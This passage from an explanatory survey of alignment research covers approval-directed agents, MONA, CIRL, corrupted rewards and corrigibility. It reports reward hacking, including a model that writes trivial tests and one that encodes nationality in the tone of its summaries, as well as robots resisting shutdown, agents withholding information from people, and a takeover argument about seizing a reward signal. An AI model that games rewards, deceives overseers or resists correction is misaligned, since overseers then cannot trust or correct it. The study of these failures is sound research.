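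However, the idealized society contains a copy of the agent. Because the copy runs the same program, the agent can infer from its own decision what the copy decides, and so what the society is likely to conclude. Suppose the agent and its copy both advise people on whether to adopt an easy goal worth 10 or a hard goal worth 4. If the agent decides to push for the easy goal, it can infer that its copy does too. If the copy is persuasive, the society chooses the easy goal, and the agent expects 10. If the agent decides to advise honestly, and the society is equally likely to choose either goal, it expects 7. P(U | a) again depends on the action, so the agent has a reason to push for the easy goal.

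The suggested repair has the agent evaluate its actions as if they made no difference to its utility function. This resembles indifference, because the agent no longer gains from ending up with an easier goal. It also resembles *causal decision theory*, which tells an agent to consider only what its action causes and ignore what the action reveals. Critics of causal decision theory often object that two identical agents who follow it will betray each other when both would do better by cooperating, because each treats the other's choice as fixed. In Demski's case, treating the copy's choice as fixed removes the incentive to steer.

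The repair also has the same weakness as indifference. If the society is equally likely to choose either goal whatever the agent does, and the agent can work out the choice before acting on it, honest and biased advice are both worth 7. This removes the agent's reason to mislead the society, but it also leaves the agent's copy with no reason to help the society decide well.

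## Fourth view: let human judgement score each action

Designing an uninfluenceable learning process requires deciding in advance which fact about people the agent should learn. Paul Christiano's approval-directed agent doesn't require that decision, because it takes whichever action a person would rate most highly now instead of trying to work out what people ultimately want.

Christiano's essay *Approval directed agents*, on the website Arbital, describes a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent that makes every choice in the same way. The agent estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating:

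a* = argmaxₐ E[V(a)].

Here V(a) is Hugh's considered rating of action a. An agent that plans to win approval in future follows a different rule:

a* = argmaxₐ Σₕ P(h | p, a) · (vₖ + … + vₘ),

where vₜ is the rating that Hugh actually gives at step t of history h. This is the reward maximizer's rule, with ratings in place of rewards.

Suppose a parcel robot has ten steps left and Hugh rates each step of honest sorting at 0.6. The robot could use one step to tell Hugh a lie, after which he would rate everything it did at 1. Sorting would earn a total of 6 and lying at least 9, so an agent that maximizes its total future rating would lie. An approval-directed agent compares only Hugh's considered ratings of the next action. It would sort, because Hugh would rate the lie 0 if he knew what it was.

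Hugh can consider distant consequences when he rates an action, so the agent may still take actions whose benefits come much later. But the foresight has to come from Hugh. In chess, for example, the agent plays moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win.

### What the overseer has to do

The agent needs only a prediction of Hugh's rating, so one Hugh can oversee many agents while doing something else. The hypothetical Hugh can also spend hours, with help from computers and assistants, on a decision the agent makes in a fraction of a second.

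The way Hugh rates actions affects how much risk the agent takes. In one of Christiano's examples, the agent thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so the agent drives across. If Hugh instead gives 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, 1 for a safe crossing and 0.999 for staying put, the expected rating for driving across is still 0.99. Staying put now has 0.999, so the agent stays put.

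Judging actions also demands less of people than judging whole futures. A later Arbital essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, points out that to evaluate a future lasting billions of years, people might first have to settle what kind of society they want and become much wiser. To rate an action, the overseer needs to know only what the agent knows. If the agent must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, Hugh only has to judge which box is more likely to contain it, given the agent's evidence.

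Observation-utility agents may resist repair, but an approval-directed agent lets people repair it or switch it off whenever Hugh would give that a high rating. This holds even if the agent believes it could serve Hugh better by continuing to run. Christiano expects mistakes in the design to do less damage for the same reason. If Hugh rates actions carelessly out of apathy, the agent behaves carelessly too, but it doesn't pursue a distorted version of his values.

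### Putting the person inside the evaluation

Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* presents approval-direction as a second use of the idea behind observation-utility agents. An observation-utility agent uses its utility module to evaluate plans, and an approval-directed agent uses the person's judgement in the same way.

| What supplies the score | If the agent maximizes later scores | If the agent uses the present judgement |
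|---|---|---|
| A program | It rewrites the program | The unaltered program gives the rewriting a low score |
| A person | It deceives or manipulates the person | The person, not yet deceived, rejects the deception |

The bottom row of the table is the hard problem of wireheading. If a plan to brainwash Hugh worked, he might then approve of it enthusiastically, but he judges the plan before it is carried out.

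Demski names two difficulties. The agent needs a learned model of human evaluation that people can trust, and it has to compete with systems that plan ahead, which have obvious advantages.

*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026) explains why no person could serve as the evaluator. Someone going about an ordinary day considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and a useful AI system might need billions or trillions of evaluations. The plans would also be expressed in terms of the system's own world model, which a person might be unable to read. A learned model therefore has to score the plans, and its scores will sometimes differ from those the person would have given.

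The stand-in also has the person's limits. Byrnes imagines a system that is trying to invent advanced nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances" (a made-up phrase). A present-day overseer would have no idea whether this was a good plan. A planner that judged ideas by their results could try it and find out.

Christiano's answer is to improve the overseer and the agent together. An agent can advise Hugh on overseeing its more capable successor, or oversee the successor directly. Hugh can also rate small steps, such as which chess positions to examine next, so that the complete system plays better than he does. Christiano later developed this into *iterated distillation and amplification* (IDA), a family of training methods in which people use AI assistants to help train better ones. Byrnes doesn't think any of those algorithms would work very well,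 but wants to keep approval-direction without them.

### Pride in being honest

Byrnes, who had earlier compared human desires to observation-utility agents, finds a model for approval-direction in human pride. In the example, a man called Alex is proud of being honest. He greatly admires someone who values honesty, also called Hugh, and would love to have Hugh's approval. Alex could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. The trick would impress the real Hugh later, but when Alex considers it, he imagines Hugh being appalled. The plan therefore seems bad to Alex now, and he is less likely to carry it out.

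In this example, the imagined Hugh does what the learned stand-in is supposed to do. Byrnes attributes Alex's pride to a hypothesized part of the brain's innate reward system and suggests something similar might work in AI systems built on the same principles as the brain. Alex might still deceive Hugh if other motives were stronger.

The example is evidence that an intelligent mind can have this kind of motivation, but it is weaker evidence about competence. Byrnes notes in the comments that a string theorist might be guided by the imagined approval of Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom ever assessed a theory in physics. This imagined approval can affect how honestly the physicist works, but the physicist can't use it to determine which theory is right. A reader also objects that if imagined approval drifts away from what is good, no feedback corrects it. Byrnes says the post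 contains no plan for aligning advanced AI, and he leaves open whether the analogy leads to a solution to either of Demski's difficulties.

### Searching for the evaluator's mistakes

Christiano's *Act based agents*, also on Arbital, argues that even a rough stand-in for human judgement is enough to avoid the worst outcomes, because a very vague understanding of people is enough to predict that they won't approve of being killed. An agent whose model is roughly right will ask people what to do and avoid manipulating them, which gives people the chance to correct its remaining errors.

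In the comments on the same Arbital essay, Christiano reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk. A system that predicts human approval might conclude that people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, under a slightly wrong definition of utility, and then kill its users because doing so scores well under that definition. Christiano replies that this would be a comically bad prediction, and that a capable system should at least be uncertain about it. Ryan Carey answers that this optimism is reasonable for actions like those people usually take, but that an agent searching for the highest rating will consider other actions too, and may find catastrophic ones that its model wrongly rates highly.

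In 2022, critics generalized this worry into an objection to any agent that searches widely for highly rated plans. Every evaluator makes mistakes, so a plan can get a high rating either because it is good or because it exploits a mistake. The more plans the agent considers, the more likely it is to find one that exploits a mistake, and if the mistake is large enough, that plan gets the highest rating.

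Suppose one possible proposal in a million is worded so persuasively that Hugh would rate it above every honest one, whatever its effects. An agent that considers ten proposals at random has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding one. An agent that considers ten million has a 99.995 per cent chance of finding at least one, which it will then choose. Judging the plan in advance doesn't help, because reading the proposal is enough to deceive Hugh.

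Ordinary errors have a milder effect of the same kind, known as the *optimizer's curse*. If all the options are equally good and Hugh's ratings have independent, normally distributed errors, the top-rated option out of ten is overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, and the top-rated option out of a million by about 4.9.

The objection also applies to an observation-utility agent whose utility function is learned. Suppose the parcel robot learned from examples to recognize sorted parcels in a predicted history. The learned function gives honest sorting a score of 10, but it gives 100 to one plan in a million, such as painting a certain pattern on the warehouse wall. A robot that considers enough plans will paint the wall. It has no incentive to tamper with the function, but that doesn't reduce the effect of mistakes already in the function.

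Designers could limit the actions the agent can choose from. An agent that can only move up, down, left or right has few ways to fool anyone, while one that can write three paragraphs of English has a vast number. Another option, called *quantilizing*, is for the agent to pick at random from the best-rated tenth of the actions a person might take. The agent is then at most ten times as likely as a person to take any particular action. If a person would take a dangerous action one time in a million, the agent would take one at most one time in 100,000. But the agent would rarely do anything much better than a person's better ideas.

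Designers could also strengthen the evaluator by showing it the reasoning behind each plan, or even the agent's whole training history. Defenders of this approach add that a good evaluator would reject any plan to make the agent much more capable without also improving the evaluator. The critics answer that checking a plan is easier than devising one only when the plan isn't built to deceive the checker. They doubt that a human-level evaluator could withstand even a human-level agent that knew how the evaluator rated plans and cared only about those ratings.

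Christiano had already acknowledged in *Approval directed agents* that an agent maximizing Hugh's approval might find and take actions that Hugh had mistakenly rated highly. He proposed making the agent's internal decisions approval-directed too, so that it would perform a calculation only if Hugh would approve of it. Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for phrases that make him give a top rating, so the agent wouldn't look for his errors, though he would still make them. Christiano thinks the most important open question is probably whether anyone can realistically build an intelligent agent this way, without goal-directed parts inside it.

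The critics would rather have an agent that cares about sorted parcels than one that cares about a high rating for sorting them. A person who thinks of three plans for the afternoon and picks the one that sounds best is using their judgement, not searching for whatever would make that judgement most favourable. This is again the difference between using an evaluator and mentioning it. Defenders reply that an agent that cares about parcels still has to learn what counts as a sorted parcel, and a wide enough search could find errors in that concept too.

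The objection is strongest against an agent that examines every possible plan, which no real system can do. How much it matters in practice depends on how common the misleading plans are and how the agent searches, and the argument doesn't establish either.

### Training without long-range incentives

The closest experimental test of approval-direction is a training method from Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine *myopic optimization*, which rewards an action without regard to later rewards, with *non-myopic approval*, in which an overseer judges how useful the action will be later. MONA trains an agent to choose

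argmaxₐ [rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)],

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high total reward for an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. Using causal influence diagrams, Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control every later state and reward. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the state and rewards that its present action produces. Those rewards include the overseer's approval, so the agent may still gain by misleading the overseer about that action.

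In two of the three experiments, the agent was the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and each task had two steps. Both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in that, under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the second step also reinforced the first.

One task was to write ten tests for a programming problem and then write a program that passed them. Another language model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The ordinary agent learned to write trivial tests. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten training runs with each method, MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

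In the other language task, the agent summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. The researchers had made up the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

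The MONA agent reached about this limit and the ordinary agent exceeded it, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in either agent's summaries. The ordinary agent had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant, for whom the correct decision in the data was rejection, than for a Welsh one, for whom it was acceptance. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's hardly changed.

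The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, was a 4 × 4 gridworld with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. If pushing in one box took 8 steps and blocking the camera to push in both took 20, the total rewards would be 0.92 and 1.80. An agent that optimized over many steps learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended.

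Training with MONA also removed the trick from an agent that always used it at the start, so the method does more than steer agents away from discovering such strategies.

### What the approval depends on

The protection depends on how the overseer determines approval. In another version of the loan task, the researchers showed each summary to a separate, fixed copy of the model and used the reward for that copy's decision as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this influenced the copy. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should reflect whether an action seems good to the overseer, not what happens afterwards. If the overseer based approval on the observed final result, MONA would become ordinary reinforcement learning.

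This restriction limits what the agent can learn, which is Demski's second difficulty. The paper's example is AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought its 37th move in one game was a blunder, but later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer who made the same mistake would not have approved the move, so MONA would probably not have taught an agent to play it.

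The agent can still surpass its overseer to some extent. Suppose the approval for each action equals the reward an expert would earn if they took over after that action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that always picks the action with the highest approval does at least as well as the expert. If approval were based on perfect play after each action instead, the agent would play perfectly.

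MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as a program that recognizes the expected tests and returns the right answers from a list. It also removes only the incentive that comes from training, so an agent might still carry out a long deceptive plan for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that the AI systems of the time probably didn't need MONA, and that monitoring them more closely was a better first step.

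The experiments leave Demski's first difficulty largely untested. In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a program that had already solved the task in the intended way, sometimes with random errors added. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this program with approval learned from examples. One statistical model estimated the probability of the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability of hacking, and the approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

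| Training | Hacked the reward | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from the original researchers' published data. The learned approval seems to have prevented hacking, but the agent failed at the task most of the time, and Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. That run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. With longer training, the agent might learn the task, or it might learn to exploit errors in the learned approval.

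## First dispute: can the agent read the evidence about people correctly?

A CIRL robot has no reason to pressure its owner into an answer, because it knows that a forced answer reveals nothing about θ. This protection assumes that the robot observes its owner's actions and knows how people with different preferences would behave. If either assumption is false, the robot can reason correctly from its evidence and still pursue the wrong goal. Researchers disagree about how likely that is, and about whether the robot would then let anyone correct it.

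### A robot that misreads its owner

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, warn that a CIRL agent could systematically misread what a person does in some state and conclude that the person wants to stay there. In their two-room example, the robot can go to either room on its own, or it can wait and let its owner press a "stay" or a "leave" button. The owner prefers the clear room, where the robot sees the buttons correctly but remains whichever one the owner presses. In the faulty room, a glitch that the robot doesn't know about makes "leave" look like "stay". Neither button works every time, so a few unexpected moves don't reveal the mistake to the robot.

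Suppose the robot starts with even odds on which room the owner prefers, and assumes that the owner presses the right button nine times out of ten. Each time the robot waits in the faulty room and the owner presses "leave", the robot sees "stay", and the odds in favour of the faulty room rise by a factor of nine. After five presses they are 59,049 to 1. The robot then remains in the faulty room and stops waiting for the owner, so it gathers no more evidence. Going back to the clear room wouldn't help, because the buttons there give no evidence about which room the owner prefers.

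A reward maximizer may settle in a state because its reward signal is false there. This CIRL robot settles in a state where its view of the owner is false, but it would leave if it knew about the error. That difference in motive doesn't make the owner any better off.

The problem in this example is that nothing the owner does in the clear room carries information about the faulty one. Critics have pointed out that the robot can move from the clear room to the faulty one, while the owner can't. Limiting its moves to the owner's would not be enough, because the robot could still arrive in the faulty room by chance and then refuse to leave.

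The misread button is less contrived than it may seem, because image-recognition networks make such errors, and slight changes to a picture can cause them. The same problem arises if the robot sees perfectly but the owner acts against their own preferences in one of the rooms, perhaps because of drugs or propaganda. It also arises if a programming mistake makes the robot treat a simple automatic process as its owner.

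### Judging a state from elsewhere

No agent can solve this problem without some limit on what can go wrong. Everitt and colleagues prove this by pairing any world in which the true reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 with a second world, where every true reward r is replaced by 1 − r and a faulty sensor turns it back into r. The agent receives the same observations in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at each step, so it cannot do well in both.

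An agent that treats the signal as evidence can still misread it. Everitt and colleagues compare an agent that maximizes observed reward with one that uses observed reward only to estimate true reward, and they regard CIRL as a way to build the second. They show that both agents can do almost as badly as possible in a class of simple worlds where the agent can reach any state, most states are good, and at most two give false readings. With ten states that might be faulty, each agent can, in the worst case, lose 0.9 per step forever, out of a maximum of 1. Even after visiting every state, the agent can't check whether the one that looks best is faulty.

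In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while in that state, so it can't check whether the observed reward is too high. *Decoupled feedback* lets the agent learn about a state's reward while in a different state. For example, a person in a laboratory might evaluate a description of the state, or the agent might read stories about similar situations.

Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent's view is faulty in at most one of them. In each state, the agent receives a report that the first state is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. If that report were wrong, the agent's view would have to be faulty in both states, so the report must be right. An ordinary reinforcement learner sees only a 0 in the first state and a 1 in the second. Either reading could be false, but not both, so three of the four possible combinations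 remain open.

For decoupled feedback to work in general, the agent must be able to observe the reward of each state in one of two ways:

- from at least one place where the designers have made sure that its view is accurate, or
- from more than 2q places, where q is the largest number of places in which its view could be faulty.

If two places could be faulty, reports from five are enough, because at least three will be correct and will agree. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can then learn every true reward in a finite expected time, and that its average loss per step falls to zero.

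CIRL meets these conditions only sometimes. A person's choice between two routes reveals something about the states those routes lead to, so the feedback is partly decoupled. In the two-room example, the agent can learn safely in the clear room, but it can't see the faulty room from there. Asking for several sources of evidence about each state helps less if a group of faulty states support one another.

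The method also assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives a report, not on what the report is about. A camera glitch fits this assumption, but a mistaken belief that the owner holds everywhere does not, because reports from five different places would all contain the same mistake. Everitt and colleagues say that irrational behaviour and poor evaluations probably need a different analysis.

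### Bridges and what people label as bridges

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski describes a related problem that arises even when every observation is accurate. Suppose designers train a system to build bridges, using examples that people have labelled as successful or not. If the system learns to recognize a bridge from camera images, it can meet that test by playing a video of a bridge in front of the camera. The designers can add this trick to the training data as a negative example, but they can't anticipate every trick.

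A better design, similar to Hibbard's model-based utility, applies the learned concept to the system's model of the physical world instead of to camera images. The system can then reject an unfamiliar trick because the plan would not produce a real bridge. If the system later revises its model of physics, it can relearn the concept from the original examples.

However, the physical world also contains the people who labelled the examples. "Building a bridge" could therefore mean being one of the situations that people recorded and labelled as a bridge for this system, rather than building a bridge. This hypothesis fits the labels at least as well as the intended one, and no negative example can rule it out, because nobody can label a situation as both positive and negative.

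Mistakes in the labels make matters worse. Suppose people label 1,000 examples and get ten wrong. If the intended concept allows for a 1 per cent error rate, it gives this set of labels a probability of about 2^−81. A hypothesis that also predicts the ten mistakes gives the labels a probability of 1. Under AIXI's weighting, that hypothesis could be 80 bits longer than the intended concept and still end up with more weight.

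Demski's tentative remedy is to ask people about made-up cases, including worlds that contain bridges but no one to label them, where the two hypotheses give different answers. This is much like decoupled feedback, and Demski notes the similarity to the work on corrupted rewards. But people can judge such cases only if the system can describe its model of the world in terms they understand, which is itself a hard problem.

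### Intervening in the data about the goal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent facing this kind of ambiguity would interfere with the signal to test whether its goal is the signal itself or what the signal represents. They argue that the result would support the first hypothesis. The agent would then have a reason to secure the signal against anyone who might interrupt it, which they conclude would probably be catastrophic.

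Cohen defends the argument in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* ("X-risk" means the risk of an existential catastrophe). The argument rests on six assumptions about an agent that plans over the long term in an environment it has to learn about.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | It might succeed without asking where its rewards come from |
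| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | It might be built to be pessimistic, or to stay close to what a person would do |
| It has no large bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the physical signal | It might only ever have seen a chessboard |
| Testing the two hypotheses is cheap by the standards of both | It might plan only a short way ahead, or have stopped learning |
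| If no theory rules out an achievement, an agent with enough options can probably manage it | Designers might seal the agent and its operator in a room until the task ends |
| A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one at a game if winning is possible | It might not be advanced enough |

The third assumption bears most directly on the bridge example. Cohen accepts that an agent that had only played chess would probably favour "the world is a chessboard" over a hypothesis about a computer on Earth that stores the score, because the chessboard is much simpler to describe. But an agent that does useful work in the physical world needs a detailed model of that world anyway, so describing the signal adds little to it. Cohen puts the probability of an existential catastrophe at 39 per cent or more, but this figure comes from adding up personal estimates of how likely each way of avoiding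 one is.

The argument extends to assistance games because the robot has to receive its evidence about the human through some physical process. It might conclude that the recorded actions reveal what the human wants, or that its goal is whatever the recordings indicate. Both hypotheses would fit ordinary experience. If the robot came to favor the second, it could gain by controlling the recordings. In the essay, Cohen says the kind of evidence is not the central issue, so replacing rewards with human actions doesn't avoid the problem.

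CIRL's formal definition does exclude this. The definition fixes the value of θ before play begins, so a robot that reasons within the game gives no probability to later recordings determining it. The disagreement is about whether anyone can give this structure to an agent that learns its own model of the world. The designers would have to specify what "the human" refers to in a model they didn't write, where it could refer to the person who presses the keys or to the keys themselves.

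Cohen also criticizes two of the remedies described so far. Everitt and colleagues proposed that an agent's reward function should evaluate its history or beliefs, to stop the agent from falsifying its inputs. Cohen replies that this requires designers to supply a perfect model of the world in advance. Evaluating made-up cases has a similar weakness, because feedback from elsewhere depends on how well the judge understands the case. If a case describes only the agent's actions and the observations that would follow, a person might approve of normal-looking observations without realizing that the actions had launched a second, hidden agent.

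### Means mistaken for ends

A robot that sees everything correctly still needs the right model of people, and a small error in that model can have large effects. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She might like vegetables better, or she might dislike them and eat them for her health. If health is the reason, a helpful robot would look for healthier ice cream, while one that misunderstood her choice would cook more vegetables.

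Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly this can go with a three-state example. The common state is worth 0 per step and is hard to leave. It leads to a state that is only a means and is worth −1 per step. The means state leads to the end the human cares about, worth a large reward M, and then the cycle starts again.

Let M be 100, and let the chance of leaving the common state be 1 in 100 per step. An agent that always moves on takes 102 steps per cycle on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward function gives the means a value of 5 instead of −1 and is otherwise correct. Under this function, moving on earns 105/102, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the means earns 5 per step, so the agent stays there forever. The human then gets −1 per step, the worst possible result.

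This error can arise when an agent learns rewards from people's choices between pairs of short sequences of events, which is a common method. The method treats these choices as depending only on the rewards within each sequence, but people also consider where a sequence leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this and the comparisons cover single steps between all the states, the agent learns the long-run value of each state instead of its reward. In the three-state example, an agent that maximizes what it has learned again stays at the means.

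Other errors come from ignoring what people believe. Suppose a program fails but hides its error messages, and its user rates it highly. An assistant that assumes the user knows everything will infer that the user likes hidden errors. If it instead assumes the user believed the program worked, it can infer that the user wants working programs. But the assistant then needs an accurate model of the user's beliefs, which is also hard to build. Designers could use large AI models to construct a range of possible belief models instead of committing to a single exact one.

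In Minecraft, Laidlaw and colleagues found a human model good enough to train a useful assistant, but they could record the relevant behaviour directly and knew every builder's goal.

### Does deference last?

A robot with a wrong idea of what people want does less harm if it still lets them switch it off. The off-switch game showed that uncertainty about what people want can give it a reason to do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that this reason won't last, because a capable robot can learn from people until it no longer needs them. This is the *problem of fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and reports an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the original work on CIRL.

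In the article's example, a robot thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off switch. The robot takes this as evidence against blue paperclips, which leaves the other two equally likely. Suppose achieving the right goal is worth 100 and the wrong one nothing. If the robot guesses, or splits its efforts evenly, it expects 50. If people could achieve 60 without the robot by pursuing the right goal themselves, accepting shutdown is worth 60, so the robot accepts.

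But the robot can also refuse to shut down, find out which goal is right and then pursue it, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned. This is worth 100 minus the utility lost in finding out, so the robot will refuse unless that loss is more than 40. A robot that expects to have this opportunity later has a reason to protect itself now.

Making human behaviour harder to interpret doesn't solve the problem. The robot defers to people only because it thinks their actions are closely connected to what they want. If that connection exists, the robot can learn from watching them, and otherwise it has no reason to defer.

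Whether the refusal is harmful depends on whether the robot's candidates include what people actually want. If people want red paperclips, the robot gives them more of what they want by refusing. If they want neither paperclips nor staples, it will become confident that they want one of the two and resist correction as firmly as a robot with a fixed goal. Astral Codex Ten identifies the crux as whether the robot could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

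Russell thinks the example is unfair because it gives probability zero to everything except three absurd goals. He argues that a sensible prior would include far more possibilities, and that while the robot was still uncertain it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Yudkowsky answers that a robot stops learning once it expects to lose more by gathering further evidence than it would gain, even if it is still uncertain. It then acts on the probability-weighted average of the goals it still considers possible. He expects that average to be disastrously far from human values for any learning rule that anyone currently knows how to write.

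Russell also argues that "keep observing" is a plan, so the off-switch analysis applies to it. If observing might do harm, for example by using scarce resources, the robot has a reason to let people veto it, and if observing is guaranteed to be harmless, nobody needs to object. This argument works as long as the robot regards a veto as informative, but it fails if every candidate utility function in the robot's prior implies that the veto is a mistake.

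Russell also replies that a robot whose goal is slightly wrong could still be much better than no robot. If maximizing the learned function gives people 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, that is probably far more than they could achieve alone. This is hard to dispute as stated, because it measures the error by its final effect, but designers can't assume that a 99.9 per cent accurate function will produce 99.9 per cent of the benefit. In the example from Marklund and colleagues, even a small mixture of means and ends leads to the worst result when M is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

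The two also disagree about how much it helps to have a machine learn human values. Russell compares this to writing a square-root algorithm, which is much easier than working out the root of a trillion-digit number in your head. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human values is probably simpler than the values themselves. But he argues that even a perfect rule would produce a machine that does what people want without letting them switch it off, and that if the rule contained a mistake, they would have no way to repair it.

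If designers had a prior that could learn human preferences, they might not need to put it in a powerful agent straight away. They could run the learning and inspect the result before anything acts on it.

### Correction when the model is wrong

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows that errors in the set of candidate reward functions can remove a robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. For example, in a small variation on the off-switch game, a robot thinks that its plan to clean the house is worth either 2 or 8 to its owner, with equal probability. The plan is actually worth −10 because the cleaning fluid would ruin an antique carpet, which none of the robot's candidate reward functions takes into account.

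The robot expects a value of 5 from acting at once. It expects the same from waiting for a perfectly rational owner, since it believes that such an owner would always approve. If it thinks the owner errs 10 per cent of the time, waiting is worth only 4.5, so it bypasses the switch. Running towards the switch would be a mistake by the owner under both candidates, and equally probable under each, so seeing it changes neither the robot's belief nor its decision.

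This robot is uncertain about the wrong things. Adding uncertainty might lead it to consider the truth, but too much also makes a robot less useful, as the simulations of the off-switch game showed.

Carey recommends looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. For example, a system might be safe as long as one small, verified module works, even if its prior or reward function contains errors. Carey also finds problems with some simple ways of building this into a value learner.

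*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes up a similar idea. It considers a class of environments where the agent can either shut down or tamper with its reward. Shutdown gives a reward of 0 from then on, and tampering replaces every later reward with a constant more than twice the normal maximum. The paper proves that an agent maximizing a single stream of reward in these environments can't satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions for accepting correction. It instead proposes giving the agent several reward functions in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after satisfying the ones for safety.

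An observation-utility agent avoids the tampering half of this result because it doesn't count the rewards it would receive after tampering. The shutdown half still applies, because an agent that expects to do more good by running has a reason to keep running. Putting shutdown first also makes the evidence easier to read, since it is much simpler to tell whether people have pressed a switch than to tell what they value. A robot could still misread the switch or keep people away from it.

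### When people see less than the robot

So far the human and the robot have mostly seen the same world. When they don't, even a robot with exactly the right objective can have reasons to hide things or to act without asking. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies this in games where each player may see only part of the situation. It defines observation interference as the robot giving the human less information than it could have with another action that has the same effects on the world.

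In the first example, the assistant has an incentive to be open. It tries to install some software, with a 50 per cent chance of success, and the human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log of the installation, the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the human doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, the human runs it only if the installation worked, for an expected value of 0.5. The assistant therefore switches on the log, even though this may expose its own failure.

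Emmons and colleagues then identify three incentives to interfere:

- *The assistant knows something it can't say.* The human is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the computer. If all it can do is remove items from the list, it should remove the incompatible ones.
- *The assistant wants to learn a preference.* The human cares a lot about one feature of a computer, but both of the computers on offer lack it. The assistant can make one appear to have the feature, watch which the human picks, and use the answer for later decisions.
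- *The human makes more mistakes with more information.* The assistant can show either a long manual or a short summary, and the summary leads to better choices on average.

The third incentive depends on a numerical model of human error. In the example, one of two settings is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The manual shows which setting is better and by how much. The summary shows only which is better, so the human values that setting at 4. As in the off-switch game, the chance that someone picks an option worth U over one worth 0 is 1/(1 + e^−U). The expected value is 4 × 0.982, or about 3.93, with the summary, and the average of 1 × 0.731 and 7 × 0.999, or about 3.86, with the manual. The assistant therefore withholds the manual. If the real person would have read it carefully, withholding it gains nothing, and the assistant has kept them less informed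 because its model of human error was wrong.

In theory, communication removes the first two incentives. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the two players can send each other unlimited messages, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference. In practice, messages take time and people may misunderstand them. The first incentive also seems less troubling if the human knows the assistant's policy, because the human can then infer from a shortened list which versions are compatible. In a simulated game about choosing products, assistants with more private information had a stronger incentive to interfere.

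Unequal information also changes the off-switch game. Suppose a robot is clearing an attic and can see whether a box holds rubbish or old letters, each with probability 1/2. Its owner can't see inside but knows whether the letters are precious or unwanted, also with probability 1/2 each. Throwing out rubbish is worth 2. Throwing out letters is worth −10 if they are precious and 10 if they are unwanted. The robot can ask "Shall I throw this box out?" but can't say what is in it.

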